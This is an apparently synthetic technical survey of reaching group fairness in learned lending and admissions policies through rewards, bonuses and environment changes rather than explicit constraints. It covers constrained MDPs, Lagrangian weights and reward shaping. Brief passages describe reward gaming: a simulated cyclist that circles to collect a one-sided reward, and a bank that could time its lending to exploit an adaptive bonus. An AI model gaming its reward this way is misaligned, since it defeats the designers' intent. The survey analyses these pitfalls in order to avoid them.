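# Fairness without explicit constraints: changing rewards and environments to reach group parity in learned decision policies

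## Group parity in decisions that change the people they affect

Lenders, colleges and employers use software that learns from past outcomes which applicants to approve. Researchers in algorithmic fairness study whether such software treats groups, such as those defined by race or gender, equally. The usual remedy is to require the software to keep some measured gap between the groups small while it maximizes profit or accuracy. The alternative is to leave the software unconstrained and change its reward, the information it receives or the circumstances in which it operates, so that the decisions that earn the most reward also treat the groups more equally.

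The field's standard example is a bank that lends repeatedly to two groups of applicants, where group 2 starts with lower credit scores than group 1. An applicant who repays earns the bank interest and gets a higher score, while one who defaults loses the bank money and gets a lower score. Many of the same people apply again later, with scores that depend on whom the bank approved before. A lending rule that looks fair today may therefore leave the groups further apart in ten years.

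Researchers model repeated decisions of this kind as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition dynamics and rewards. In the lending case a state is an applicant's score and group, and the actions are to approve or to reject. The transition dynamics are the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, for instance the chance that an approved applicant with a middling score repays and moves up. The reward is the bank's profit or loss. A *policy* is the rule, learned or fixed, that maps what the bank observes to an action, and its *return* is the total reward it collects over time, usually with later rewards discounted:

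$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[R_0+\gamma R_1+\gamma^2 R_2+\dots\bigr]$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward in round $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma=0.9$, a profit ten rounds away counts about a third as much as the same profit today. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a policy with a high return is found largely by trial and error.

Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019) fully specify one such lending model in *Fairness with Dynamics*. The bank in effect keeps a tally of good and bad marks for each applicant and uses the share of good marks as its estimate of the chance of repayment. With 6 good marks and 4 bad ones, the estimate is 60%. A repayment adds a good mark and raises the estimate to 64%, while a default adds a bad mark and lowers it to 55%. The model can also add part of a bad mark for a rejection, because a rejected applicant may turn to more expensive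 loans and end up poorer. It has separate rewards for the bank's profit and the applicant's benefit, which is 1 for a loan and 0 for a rejection.

The same loan may affect different groups differently. In *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics*, Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk and colleagues (2024) define a group-conditioned MDP, in which the reward $R(s,a,g)$ and the transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a,g)$ depend on the state $s$, the action $a$ and the group $g$. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *What Hides behind Unfairness?*, use much the same model but describe it as one MDP per group, all with the same states and actions. If a repaid loan raises a score by two points in group 1 and by one point in group 2, the two MDPs have different transition dynamics, and the groups' scores will diverge even if the bank treats everyone identically.

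### Four ways to compare the groups

Write $a=1$ for an approval, $y=1$ for an applicant who would repay, and $x_t$ for a score in round $t$.

- Decision parity means equal approval rates: $P(a=1\mid g=1)=P(a=1\mid g=2)$.
- Recall parity means equal approval rates among the people who would have repaid: $P(a=1\mid y=1,g=1)=P(a=1\mid y=1,g=2)$. Its other common name is equality of opportunity.
- Return parity means that the expected returns of the groups differ by no more than a small tolerance: $|J(\pi,g=1)-J(\pi,g=2)|\le\epsilon$.
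- The state gap is the difference between the groups in the condition that the decisions affect, here the average score: $\mathbb{E}[x_t\mid g=1]-\mathbb{E}[x_t\mid g=2]$.

Decision parity and recall parity make sense for a single round of decisions, but the state gap is of interest because it changes over time. Yin, Raab and colleagues treat long-term fairness as a reinforcement learning problem and give equal population states as an example of a goal that static definitions of fairness cannot express.

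A small example shows how much these measures can differ. Each group has 100 applicants, of whom 80 in group 1 and 40 in group 2 would repay a loan. The bank knows which applicants would repay and approves them first. A repaid loan earns the bank 1 and raises the borrower's score by one point, while a default costs the bank 1 and lowers the score by one point.

| Policy | Approval rate (group 1 / group 2) | Recall (group 1 / group 2) | Profit per applicant, and average score change (group 1 / group 2) |
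|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone who would repay | 80% / 40% | 100% / 100% | 0.8 / 0.4 |
| Approve 60 people in each group | 60% / 60% | 75% / 100% | 0.6 / 0.2 |
| Approve 40 people in each group | 40% / 40% | 50% / 100% | 0.4 / 0.4 |

Approving everyone who would repay satisfies only recall parity and widens the state gap by 0.4 points. Approving 60 people in each group satisfies decision parity but widens the gap by the same amount. Approving 40 in each group also satisfies decision parity, earns the bank the same from both groups and leaves the gap unchanged, but half of the people in group 1 who would repay don't get a loan. The bank earns 120 in total if it approves everyone who would repay and 80 under either equal quota, so a rule that requires only equal approval rates gives it no reason to prefer the quota that leaves the gap unchanged.

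Return parity depends on whose reward goes into the return. The table uses the bank's profit. If the reward is instead the applicant's benefit in Wen and colleagues' sense, counted as 1 per loan, 60 approvals in each group also satisfy return parity for that round.

Papers in this field use "demographic parity" in different senses. It usually means decision parity, as it does in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018). Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues follow an earlier reinforcement learning paper in using it for return parity, although their example is a credit model with similar approval rates. Wen and colleagues define it as equal average benefit to the applicants over time, which becomes decision parity when the benefit is simply the loan. Two papers can therefore both report demographic parity when one has equalised approvals and the other has equalised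 something close to profit. From here on, "decision parity" and "return parity" distinguish the two.

Recall parity is hard to measure in practice because the bank never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, show that a bank cannot solve this by looking only at its approved customers. Their approval rate is 100% in every group, so the measured gap in recall is always zero, however unfair the policy. If the bank instead fills in the missing outcomes with predictions, errors in those predictions can hide a real gap or create a false one. Most experiments in this literature avoid the problem because they use simulations, where the programmer knows every applicant's chance of repaying.

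### When a fair rule does harm

Before 2018, researchers mostly judged fairness criteria on a population at a single point in time. Liu and colleagues studied how a lending rule affects a disadvantaged group's scores one step later, and found that decision parity and recall parity can each raise the group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it.

Their model has two ingredients for each score $x$: the bank's expected profit from a loan, and $\Delta(x)$, the borrower's expected change in score. If $\pi_g(x)$ is the share of group $g$ with score $x$ and $\tau_g(x)$ is the probability that the bank approves such a person, the group's average score changes by

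$$\Delta\mu_g=\sum_x \pi_g(x)\,\tau_g(x)\,\Delta(x)$$

A default usually hurts the bank more than the borrower, relative to what each gains from a repayment. Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank 1 and a default costs it 4, while a repayment adds 1 point to the borrower's credit score and a default subtracts 2. The bank then breaks even on applicants who repay with probability 80%, and the borrower breaks even at 67%. An unconstrained bank that maximizes profit lends only above 80%, where loans raise scores on average, so under this assumption it never lowers a group's average score. But it also turns down applicants between 67% and 80%, who would benefit from loans on average.

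As the bank approves more applicants in group 2, highest scores first, the group's average gain grows until the next applicant in line has a 67% chance of repaying. The gain then shrinks and, with enough further lending, turns negative. Liu and colleagues call this relationship the outcome curve. A fairness constraint that raises the approval rate slightly helps group 2. One that raises it further can leave the group worse off than it would be under an unconstrained bank ("relative harm"), or with a lower average score than it had before any lending ("active harm").

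The strength of the push depends a lot on the sizes of the groups. Suppose that in the earlier example, with these new payoffs, group 1 has 900 applicants and group 2 still has 100. Under decision parity, each percentage point added to the common approval rate between 40% and 80% brings the bank nine more good loans in group 1 and one more default in group 2. The bank gains 9 and loses 4 with each point, so it raises the rate to 80%. In group 2, 40 people then repay and 40 default, and the average score falls by 0.4 points. Without the constraint, the bank would have approved only the 40 who repay, and the average would have risen by 0.4.

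Recall parity is often the more cautious of the two rules, but Liu and colleagues found settings in which it harms the disadvantaged group and decision parity helps, as well as the reverse. Recall parity can even reduce lending to the disadvantaged group when an unconstrained bank approves a smaller share of that group than of the other, but a larger share of its reliable borrowers. Equalising recall then means lending less to the disadvantaged group. Experiments on American credit score data from 2003 agreed with the theory under several assumptions about profits and score changes.

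The model covers a single round and assumes that a rejection leaves a person's score unchanged on average. Both parity rules also look better if the bank systematically underestimates group 2, because an unconstrained bank then lends the group too little and a parity rule has more room to help. So the result shows that parity constraints can backfire, not that they generally do. It also shows that predicting whether they will requires a model of what happens after the decision, and later work has taken that as its starting point. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) similarly warns that off-the-shelf fairness methods may not deliver long-term fairness.

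### The lending and admissions simulations

In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google simulated the lending model over many rounds. They released their code as ML-fairness-gym, a set of simulated environments that researchers have used to test most later methods in this area. At each step of the lending simulation (Srinivasan 2020, *ML-fairness-gym*), the program draws an applicant and shows the bank the person's score and group. The bank approves or rejects the applicant. If it approves, the program decides at random whether the applicant repays, with a probability that depends on the score, and then adjusts the score and the bank's cash. The applicant goes back into the population and may apply again.

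D'Amour's team compared a bank that maximises profit with one that does so subject to recall parity at every step. The bank with the constraint gave group 2 significantly more loans. It also lent to people in group 2 who could not repay, which lowered their scores and left a wider credit gap than under the profit-maximising bank. Whether group 2 was worse off depends on whether one counts loans or scores, as Srinivasan concedes.

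The team also found that equal recall at every step does not guarantee equal recall overall. Suppose the bank approves 50% of reliable borrowers in both groups in one year and 90% in both groups the next. If group 1 has 100 reliable applicants in each year, its overall recall is 70%. If group 2 has 150 in the first year and 50 in the second, its overall recall is 60%. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of the data does not hold in the whole. It arises here because the population changes from year to year.

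Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues later rebuilt the environment and published its parameters. Each run lasts 10,000 steps and has a population of 1,000 people, half in each group, with scores from 1 to 7. The chance of repayment rises linearly from 30% at the lowest score to 90% at the highest. A repayment adds 1 to both the bank's profit and the borrower's score, and a default subtracts 1 from both. A loan to someone with a score of 2 therefore lowers both by 0.2 on average, while a loan at a score of 3 leaves both unchanged on average. In a second version, repayment also depends on a hidden trait, conscientiousness, which is unrelated to group. This allows for people whose low scores reflect a short credit history and are a poor guide to their reliability.

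Their results slightly complicate the 2020 findings. In the version without the hidden trait, the bank constrained to equal recall finished with a smaller credit gap than the profit-maximising one, 2.71 against 3.08. They measure the gap as the average distance people would have to move along the scale to turn one group's score distribution into the other's, whereas the Google team compared average repayment probabilities, which may explain part of the difference in results. Still, it seems that a recall constraint can widen the gap but does not regularly do so. The constraint still did not produce equal recall over the whole run, with the constrained bank's recall at 83% in group 1 and 73% in group 2.

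In the admissions simulation, applicants respond to the admission rule. A college admits people on a test score, and applicants can pay to raise it, for instance through coaching, without becoming more likely to graduate. A college that expects this can set a higher cutoff. But then qualified applicants who would have met the old cutoff may have to pay to get in, and poorer ones may be unable to. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018), which supplied the underlying model, found that such costs can fall disproportionately on disadvantaged groups, and that the disparity grows as the institution does more to guard against manipulation. SwissCognitive's *Google's New ML Fairness Gym Has a Clear Mission* (2020) lists the kinds of decision-maker that D'Amour's team at Google compared: one that fixes a simple rule at the outset, one that fixes a rule designed to withstand manipulation,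 and one that starts with unmanipulated scores and keeps retraining on the manipulated scores that follow. The team considered the retraining version a reasonable model of real deployed systems.

In the admissions environment of Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues, applicants have scores from 1 to 10, averaging 8 in group 1 and 5 in group 2. Each applicant also has a hidden budget, averaging 4 in group 1 and 2 in group 2. At each of 1,000 steps, the program draws one applicant, who has a 50% chance of being able to buy a higher score if the budget allows. Budgets run down over time and admitted applicants leave the pool, so early decisions affect who applies later. Besides recall, the experimenters track the *social burden*, the average cost a group's members must pay to be admitted.

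In this environment, the college receives a reward of 1 for admitting someone who succeeds, loses 1 for rejecting someone who would have succeeded, and otherwise gets nothing. If that description is complete, a wrong admission carries no penalty, and a college that admits everybody gets the highest possible return with perfect recall in both groups, so fairness and reward would not conflict. Yet the unconstrained learners in the experiments admitted only about a quarter of group 2's likely graduates, and earned about as much reward as policies that admitted nearly all of them. The published description of the payoffs may be incomplete, and results from this environment are weak evidence about how much reward a policy must give up to be fair.

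According to VentureBeat's *Google's ML-fairness-gym lets researchers study the long-term effects of AI's decisions*, ML-fairness-gym's creators cautioned that its environments are not meant to be highly realistic and that the best policy in a simulation will not necessarily work in the real world. In 2024, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues described the Google environments as the only well-established benchmark in the area. Newer test beds exist, such as *MAFE* (2025), in which several decision-makers interact.

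### Constraints and the other places to intervene

A fairness constraint normally restricts the search for a policy to those that satisfy $|D(\pi)|\le\epsilon$, where $D$ is the chosen disparity and $\epsilon$ the tolerance. Maximising $J(\pi)$ under this constraint is called a *constrained MDP*. Valdrighi and colleagues require the constraint to hold in every round, while Wen and colleagues apply it to a discounted average over all rounds. For an MDP with known dynamics and a limited number of states, Wen and colleagues can solve the problem exactly by searching over $\lambda(s,a)$, the discounted share of time that a policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. The bank's return and each group's average benefit are both weighted sums of these shares, so the problem is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. Dividing $\lambda(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ then gives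 the policy's probability of taking action $a$ there. The best fair policy sometimes has to randomise, approving perhaps 30% of the applicants at a certain score, whereas an MDP without constraints always has an optimal policy that does not randomise. In some MDPs no policy meets the constraint, but this cannot happen when an applicant's benefit depends only on the decision, because the bank could always approve everyone with the same probability. When the dynamics are unknown, many learning algorithms penalise violations using a weight called a Lagrange multiplier, which they adjust during training, generally with weaker guarantees.

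All of this assumes a decision-maker willing to impose the constraint. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues object that the decision-maker may not impose it in practice, and that constrained optimisation adds complexity and extra settings to tune. A *designer* is whoever sets the reward or the environment, such as a regulator. The designer can change those parts of the MDP and leave the bank's learning algorithm as it is.

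A regulator could change the reward by paying a bonus for each repaid loan in group 2, and a bank that maximises its return would then lend differently. Liu and colleagues considered a more direct change of objective, in which the bank maximises the disadvantaged group's average score gain and accepts a limited loss of profit. The bank then lends to the group up to the peak of its outcome curve, or until it reaches the limit on lost profit. This avoids the overlending that parity rules can cause, but only to the extent that the bank predicts score changes correctly.

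A designer can also change the observations. Banks may already override an applicant's credit score in certain circumstances, and a rule could have them record a larger increase after a repayment by someone in group 2. This changes the *observation dynamics*, which are how the information shown to the bank changes over time. The designer can instead change the transition dynamics through subsidies, training or extra places, which is *environment redesign*. If a borrower has a 40% chance of repaying, an extra point on the displayed score may get that person a loan but leaves the chance at 40%, while a subsidy that makes the instalments affordable can raise it.

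## When a reward can replace a constraint and when it cannot

A regulator who pays a bank for each loan to a disadvantaged group hopes to get the effect of a fairness constraint without imposing one. Optimisation theory partly supports this hope, because it has a standard method for turning a constraint into a term in the reward.

### From a constraint to a bonus

Let $V_0(\pi)$ be the bank's average profit per round in the long run under policy $\pi$. Let $V_1(\pi)$ be the long-run average of a second reward $r_1$ that measures whatever the constraint concerns, for instance 1 for each loan to the disadvantaged group and 0 otherwise. Averages make the numbers easier to follow than discounted returns, and the argument is the same for both. The constrained problem is

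$$\max_\pi V_0(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_1(\pi)\ge c$$

The *Lagrangian* merges the two parts, with the Lagrange multiplier $w\ge 0$ as the weight:

$$L(\pi,w)=V_0(\pi)+w\,\bigl(V_1(\pi)-c\bigr)$$

Suppose an opponent sees the bank's policy and then picks $w$ to minimise $L$. If the policy meets the constraint, the term in brackets is zero or positive, so the opponent can do no better than $w=0$, which leaves the bank with $V_0$. If the policy violates the constraint, the opponent can lower $L$ without limit by raising $w$. A bank that maximises $L$ against this opponent therefore solves the constrained problem.

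Now suppose that the weight is fixed in advance. Since $V_0$ and $V_1$ are averages of per-round rewards, $L$ is too, and the reward is

$$r_w(s,a)=r_0(s,a)+w\,\bigl(r_1(s,a)-c\bigr)$$

Maximising this objective is an ordinary MDP problem without constraints, which any reinforcement learning algorithm can tackle. The bank receives an extra reward of $w$ for each unit of $r_1$. The remaining term, $-wc$, is the same for every policy, so it does not affect which policy is best as long as $w$ stays fixed.

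Constrained MDPs also have no *duality gap*, a result that *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) takes from earlier work. If the opponent moves first and chooses the best weight $w^\star$, the highest $L$ the bank can reach equals the profit of the best policy that meets the constraint. This equality does not guarantee that a regulator who knows $w^\star$ can pay it as a bonus and drop the constraint.

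### A bonus that cannot split the loans

Suppose a bank can make one loan per period. A loan to group A earns 1.0 and a loan to group B earns 0.6, and each group should get half the loans. If $p$ is the share that goes to B, the bank's average profit is $1-0.4p$, so an even split earns 0.8. Without this requirement, the bank would maximize profit by lending only to A, so the part of the requirement that matters is $p\ge 1/2$.

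With a bonus $b$ for each loan to B, the bank maximises $1+(b-0.4)p$. This is linear in $p$, so every loan goes to A if $b$ is below 0.4 and to B if $b$ is above 0.4. At exactly 0.4, the bank earns 1.0 per period, including the bonus, whatever it does. The even split is then one of the best policies, but so is lending only to A, and in practice tiny errors in the bank's estimates would determine which policy it chooses. A regulator who offers 0.41 to be safe moves every loan to B, and the bank's profit before the bonus falls to 0.6.

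The duality result still holds here. For a given bonus, the highest value of $L$ is the larger of $1-b/2$ (all loans to A) and $0.6+b/2$ (all loans to B). The opponent minimizes this at $b=0.4$, where both equal 0.8, the profit from an even split. So the optimal weight gives the best fair policy's profit but doesn't identify that policy.

Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, calls the mistaken inference the *scalarization fallacy* and compares it to a mistake in rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, every strategy has the same expected result, including always playing rock. But always playing rock is safe only if the opponent never reacts. Similarly, lending only to A is as good as an even split when the bonus is 0.4, but an opponent who could adjust the bonus would raise it.

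### Deterministic and random policies

The loan example has a single state and two actions, but the same failure occurs whenever only random policies solve the constrained problem. With any fixed weight, the weighted reward defines an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic optimal policy (one that never randomises), and that policy doesn't solve the constrained problem.

In Wen and colleagues' linear program, the achievable combinations of the time shares $\lambda(s,a)$ form a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. A per-step reward scores each policy by a weighted sum of its shares, which always reaches its maximum at some corner. A constraint cuts through the solid and creates new corners, often partway along an edge that joins two deterministic policies, and the policies at these new corners randomise. A fixed bonus can at most change the weights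 so that all policies along that edge score equally. In the loan example, the solid is the line from $p=0$ to $p=1$, and the constraint cuts it in the middle.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an example with dynamics, which they call the monitoring problem. An agent moves between three places, $R_0$, $R_1$ and $R_2$. From $R_0$ it must go to $R_1$ or $R_2$, and from either of those it can stay or go back to $R_0$. It must spend at least a third of its time in $R_1$, at least a third in $R_2$, and as much as possible in $R_0$. Choosing between the two available moves by tossing a fair coin solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

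We can replace the two requirements with rewards $w_1$ and $w_2$ for each step in $R_1$ and $R_2$, alongside a reward of 1 for each step in $R_0$. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to $R_0$ whenever it can and spends half its time there, which leaves too little for the other two. If $w_1$ is above 1 and larger than $w_2$, the agent goes to $R_1$ and stays there. If $w_2$ is above 1 and larger than $w_1$, it does the same in $R_2$. If both weights equal 1, all three places give the same reward, so every policy is optimal and finding the right one is as hard as the original problem.

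Under a random lending policy, two identical applicants may get different decisions. Szepesvári observes that it is often hard to persuade people to accept randomisation because it raises questions of accountability and explainability. But requiring a deterministic policy can lower the return, in the worst case by the whole difference between the best and the worst policy. In the loan example, the only deterministic one-state policy that gives B at least half of the loans gives B all of them, and it earns 0.6 instead of 0.8. Even checking whether any deterministic policy meets a set of constraints is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

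### How much this matters for a lender

The failure depends on ties, and real applicants differ more than those in the example. Suppose that one applicant from each group turns up each period. The applicant from A would still earn the bank 1.0, but the one from B would earn it an amount spread evenly between 0.2 and 1.0, with an average of 0.6 as before. With a bonus of 0.4, the bank lends to B whenever that applicant would earn it more than 0.6, which is half of the time. The loans therefore split evenly without any randomisation by the bank, which now earns 0.9 on average because it picks the better applicants from B. A small error in the bonus changes the split only slightly. With a bonus of 0.41, B gets 51% of the loans.

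This fits a result by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, who prove that the optimal weight recovers the constrained solution when only one policy maximises the weighted reward. Here, ties almost never occur. Most lenders fall between the two examples, with applicants sorted into a limited number of score bands. Szepesvári cites a textbook result that, with one constraint, an optimal policy never needs to randomise in more than one state. If a decision affects only the current round and no two bands tie at the same bonus, a well-chosen bonus should miss the target by at most the share of applicants in one band. When decisions affect later rounds, the miss can be larger because a different action in one state may change how often the bank reaches all the other states. In the monitoring problem, a tiny change in a weight cuts the share of time the agent spends in $R_0$ from half to zero.

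*ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) points out that a fixed weight also works well when the requirement is close to the highest or lowest achievable level. For example, if B is supposed to get every loan, any bonus above 0.4 is enough.

Fixed penalties can fail more badly with neural networks than in the loan example. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against using them as the default for strict requirements in deep learning. A fixed penalty is sound when the problem is convex (roughly, when there are no separate valleys in which an optimiser can get stuck) and the designer knows the right coefficient. If the problem is not convex, there may be no right coefficient. Their example is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ below some limit between 0 and 1. With a penalty of $c\sin x$, if $c$ is below 1,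 the minimum is at $\pi/2$, which violates the limit. If $c$ is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which is needlessly cautious. At $c=1$ the two ends tie, but the correct answer lies between them and is not among the tied solutions, as it was in the loan example.

Even where a good penalty coefficient exists, it can be hard to find. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier that had to assign one class an average probability of at least 70%, which resembles a minimum approval rate. They tried 20 coefficients spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. When they instead let the coefficient adjust during training, 15 of 20 settings for the speed of adjustment hit the target. The classifier that hit the target was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the nearest fixed penalty that met the requirement.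 They concede that a finer search might have found a working coefficient, but the comparison seems fair as a measure of tuning effort.

They also argue that an explicit constraint makes accountability easier, which matters directly to regulators. If a rule requires the gap between groups to be zero, anyone can check whether it is. If there is only a penalty coefficient, someone can lower it a little, call this tuning and report only accuracy. But they accept that a penalty is the more natural choice when fairness is one preference to weigh against others, with no clear threshold.

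### Why no per-step reward measures an absolute gap

A bonus for B pushes lending only toward B, but a designer might prefer a reward that falls as the gap between the groups grows, whichever group is ahead. In the loan example, the signed gap between the groups' shares is $(1-p)-p=1-2p$, which is easy to write as a per-period reward of 1 for a loan to A and −1 for a loan to B. The absolute gap $|1-2p|$ is 1 if all loans go to one group and 0 if they are split evenly.

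Suppose a reward gives $x$ for a loan to A and $y$ for a loan to B. Its average is $(1-p)x+py$, which for an even split is exactly halfway between $x$ and $y$. No choice of $x$ and $y$ can make this reward favour small gaps, because the even split would need a higher average than both extremes. Penalizing the absolute gap in each separate period doesn't work either. One group gets a loan and the other doesn't, so the gap is always 1 and every policy gets the same penalty. This differs from penalizing the absolute value of the average gap, which is generally smaller than the average of the absolute gaps.

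Suppose an objective ranks policies by several returns, such as one for each group. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that, for any such objective, a single per-step reward can reproduce the ranking only if it follows a weighted sum of the returns. A single reward therefore can't reproduce a ranking by the absolute gap between groups' returns. Nor can it reproduce the objective of maximising profit subject to a minimum for some other return, except in degenerate cases, such as when every policy meets the minimum. Maximising the return of the worse-off group is also ruled out, unless the same group is worse off under every policy.

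Skalse and Abate require a reward to rank all policies correctly, not just to put the right one at the top. They note that the easier task is always possible for a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. For example, a designer could give a reward of 1 for each action that matches the desired policy and 0 for any other, but to write down that reward the designer must already have the policy. The full ranking matters in practice because learning algorithms in complex environments rarely reach the optimum, and a reward that ranks the other policies wrongly may lead them to a bad one. Settling for the easier task also doesn't help with the even split in the loan example, because that policy isn't deterministic.

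The result also depends on what the state contains. If a state describes the whole population, it includes both groups' current average scores, so a per-step reward can include a penalty for the absolute difference between them. This reward is valid, but it penalizes the gap at each step rather than the gap between the groups' averages over the whole period. If A is ten points ahead one year and B is ten points ahead the next, the penalty is 10 in both years, although the groups' two-year averages are equal. For a regulator who cares about the gap at each moment, the per-step penalty may well be the better measure.

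When the dynamics are known, a designer can work with the absolute gap directly instead of using a single reward. The condition $|V_A-V_B|\le\epsilon$ is equivalent to the two linear conditions $V_A-V_B\le\epsilon$ and $V_B-V_A\le\epsilon$, so linear programming can also handle parity penalties.

### Letting the bonus follow the shortfall

A bank can split its loans evenly without tossing a coin if it lends to A and B in turn. It only has to remember who got the last loan. The remedy that Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose supplies this kind of memory through the weight itself. They divide time into epochs and update the weight after each one:

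$$w_{k+1}=\max\bigl\{0,\;w_k-\eta\,(\bar r_{1,k}-c)\bigr\}$$

Here $\bar r_{1,k}$ is the average of $r_1$ during epoch $k$ and $\eta$ is a step size. The weight rises when the bank misses the requirement and falls when the bank exceeds it.

In the loan example with one-period epochs, a starting bonus of 0 and $\eta=0.12$, each loan to A adds 0.06 to the bonus and each loan to B subtracts 0.06. The first seven loans go to A, which raises the bonus to 0.42. The eighth goes to B, which lowers it to 0.36, and the ninth goes to A, which raises it back to 0.42. The loans alternate from then on. After 1,000 periods B has received 497 loans, or 49.7%, and its share keeps approaching half.

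Throughout this process, the bonus equals 0.12 times B's accumulated shortfall in loans. Because it records that shortfall, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues treat this weight as part of the state. During training, the agent can use any standard algorithm to learn what to do in many combinations of state and weight, with the weight held fixed in each. When the policy is in use, the update rule adjusts the weight and the agent changes its behaviour in response.

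Their theorem guarantees that, with probability one, the long-run average of $r_1$ reaches the required level $c$. It also guarantees that the expected long-run average of the main reward is at most $\eta B^2/2$ below that of the best policy that meets the constraint, where $B$ is the largest possible difference between $r_1$ and $c$ in a single step. In the loan example, $B$ is 0.5, so the expected loss is at most 0.015 per period.

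The theorem assumes that the agent has found the best policy for each weight, and that the average reward in an epoch is an unbiased estimate of the policy's long-run average, although a more technical version relaxes this second condition. It also assumes that some policy meets every requirement with room to spare. This is possible if at least half of the loans must go to B, but not if at least half must also go to A, so a designer who wants two-sided parity has to allow a small tolerance.

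More importantly for fairness, the guarantee covers only the average over a long run, not any particular stretch of it. In the example, B gets none of the first seven loans. The bank also can't stop updating the bonus and keep its current policy, because that policy lends to only one group. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues tested the method on a larger monitoring task, in which an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. But the main reward was always zero in this test, so it provides evidence that the method satisfies constraints, not that it does so without giving up much reward.

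A regulator could run such a scheme from outside by announcing a new bonus each quarter, but the theorem assumes that the agent treats the current weight as fixed. A bank that looks ahead could instead lend only to A until the bonus is very large, then alternate between the groups and collect the large bonus on every second loan. Including the term $-wc$ in the payment, which made no difference while the weight was fixed, prevents this. The bank then receives $b/2$ for each loan to B and pays $b/2$ for each loan to A, so the payments nearly cancel when loans alternate, however high the bonus. With the update rule above, the bank's average gain from the payments can't exceed 0.015 per period in the long run.

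Other researchers have tried to make the learner settle on a single random policy instead. The usual algorithms adjust the policy and the weight together, and often only the average over training approaches the right answer. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker to walk while keeping its height below a limit. In a single training run, the walker swung between walking normally and lying on the ground, though averaging over several runs hid this. They correct each update using the change since the previous one, and prove that the final policy then converges in an idealised version of the problem. The correction has to apply to both the policy and the weight. Szepesvári simulated a problem with the same structure as the loan example and found that the policy converged, slowly, when the weight adjusted faster than the policy. When the policy adjusted faster, as is more common in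 the literature, it kept swinging between the two extremes.

A fixed reward can also enforce the constraint if the state includes a suitable tally. In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) add the cost accumulated so far to the state and penalise every run that exceeds a limit. In a ten-period version of the loan example, the cost could be 1 for each loan to A and the limit 5. A run that exceeds the limit loses a fixed amount of reward for every loan to A. If that amount is above 0.2, the bank does best by making exactly five loans to each group, and it earns 0.8 per period. In general, Jiang and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty guarantees that the constraint holds, but not that the policy is the best available. When costs depend on chance, a bank that stays within the limit in nearly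 every run may be more cautious than a constraint on the average cost requires.

### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Some additions to the reward have no effect on the best policy at all, whatever their size. *Reward shaping* means adding terms to the reward in order to change what an agent learns or how fast it learns. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, studied additions of the form

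$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\Phi$, the *potential*, assigns a number to each state. The proof that such *potential-based shaping* leaves optimal policies unchanged takes one line if $\Phi$ is bounded. Over a whole run, the discounted sum of the additions is

$$\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\bigr)+\bigl(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\bigr)+\dots=-\Phi(s_0)$$

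Everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, which doesn't depend on the policy. All policies gain or lose the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

This means that a plausible fairness reward can fail to favor narrowing the gap between groups. Suppose the potential is minus the gap between two groups' average scores, so that the bank appears to be rewarded for narrowing it. The gap starts at 10 points and $\gamma$ is 0.9. A bank that closes the gap immediately receives 10 in the first round and nothing afterwards. A bank that leaves the gap at 10 receives $10-0.9\times 10=1$ in every round, which also has a discounted value of 10. A bank that immediately doubles the gap and leaves it there loses 8 in the first round and receives 2 in each later round, and its discounted total is also 10.

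Potential-based terms can still speed up learning. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common algorithms, they have the same effect as changing the initial estimates of each action's value. They might therefore lead to a fairer policy if a bank stops training early, but a regulator has no guarantee of this, and the effect should fade with further training.

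Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that apart from rescaling, any reward change that is not potential-based can alter the optimal policy in some MDP. A fairness reward meant to change the optimal policy therefore cannot be purely potential-based, and the same applies to reward corrections that an algorithm learns from differences between groups. But such rewards can also change the policy in unintended ways. In slides on the paper, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) recounts an experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise riding away from it. The cyclist rode in circles near the starting point.

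The lending equivalent is a bonus whenever group B's average score rises, with no charge when it falls. A bank could earn more from scores that repeatedly fall and recover than from scores that stay high. If the regulator charges for falls at the same rate, the term added to the bank's reward becomes $x'-x$, where $x$ and $x'$ are B's average scores before and after the round. This equals $(\gamma x'-x)+(1-\gamma)x'$. The first part is potential-based and doesn't affect the best policy, so the added incentive comes only from the second part, a small payment each round in proportion to B's average score.

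## Adding parity penalties and welfare functions to the objective

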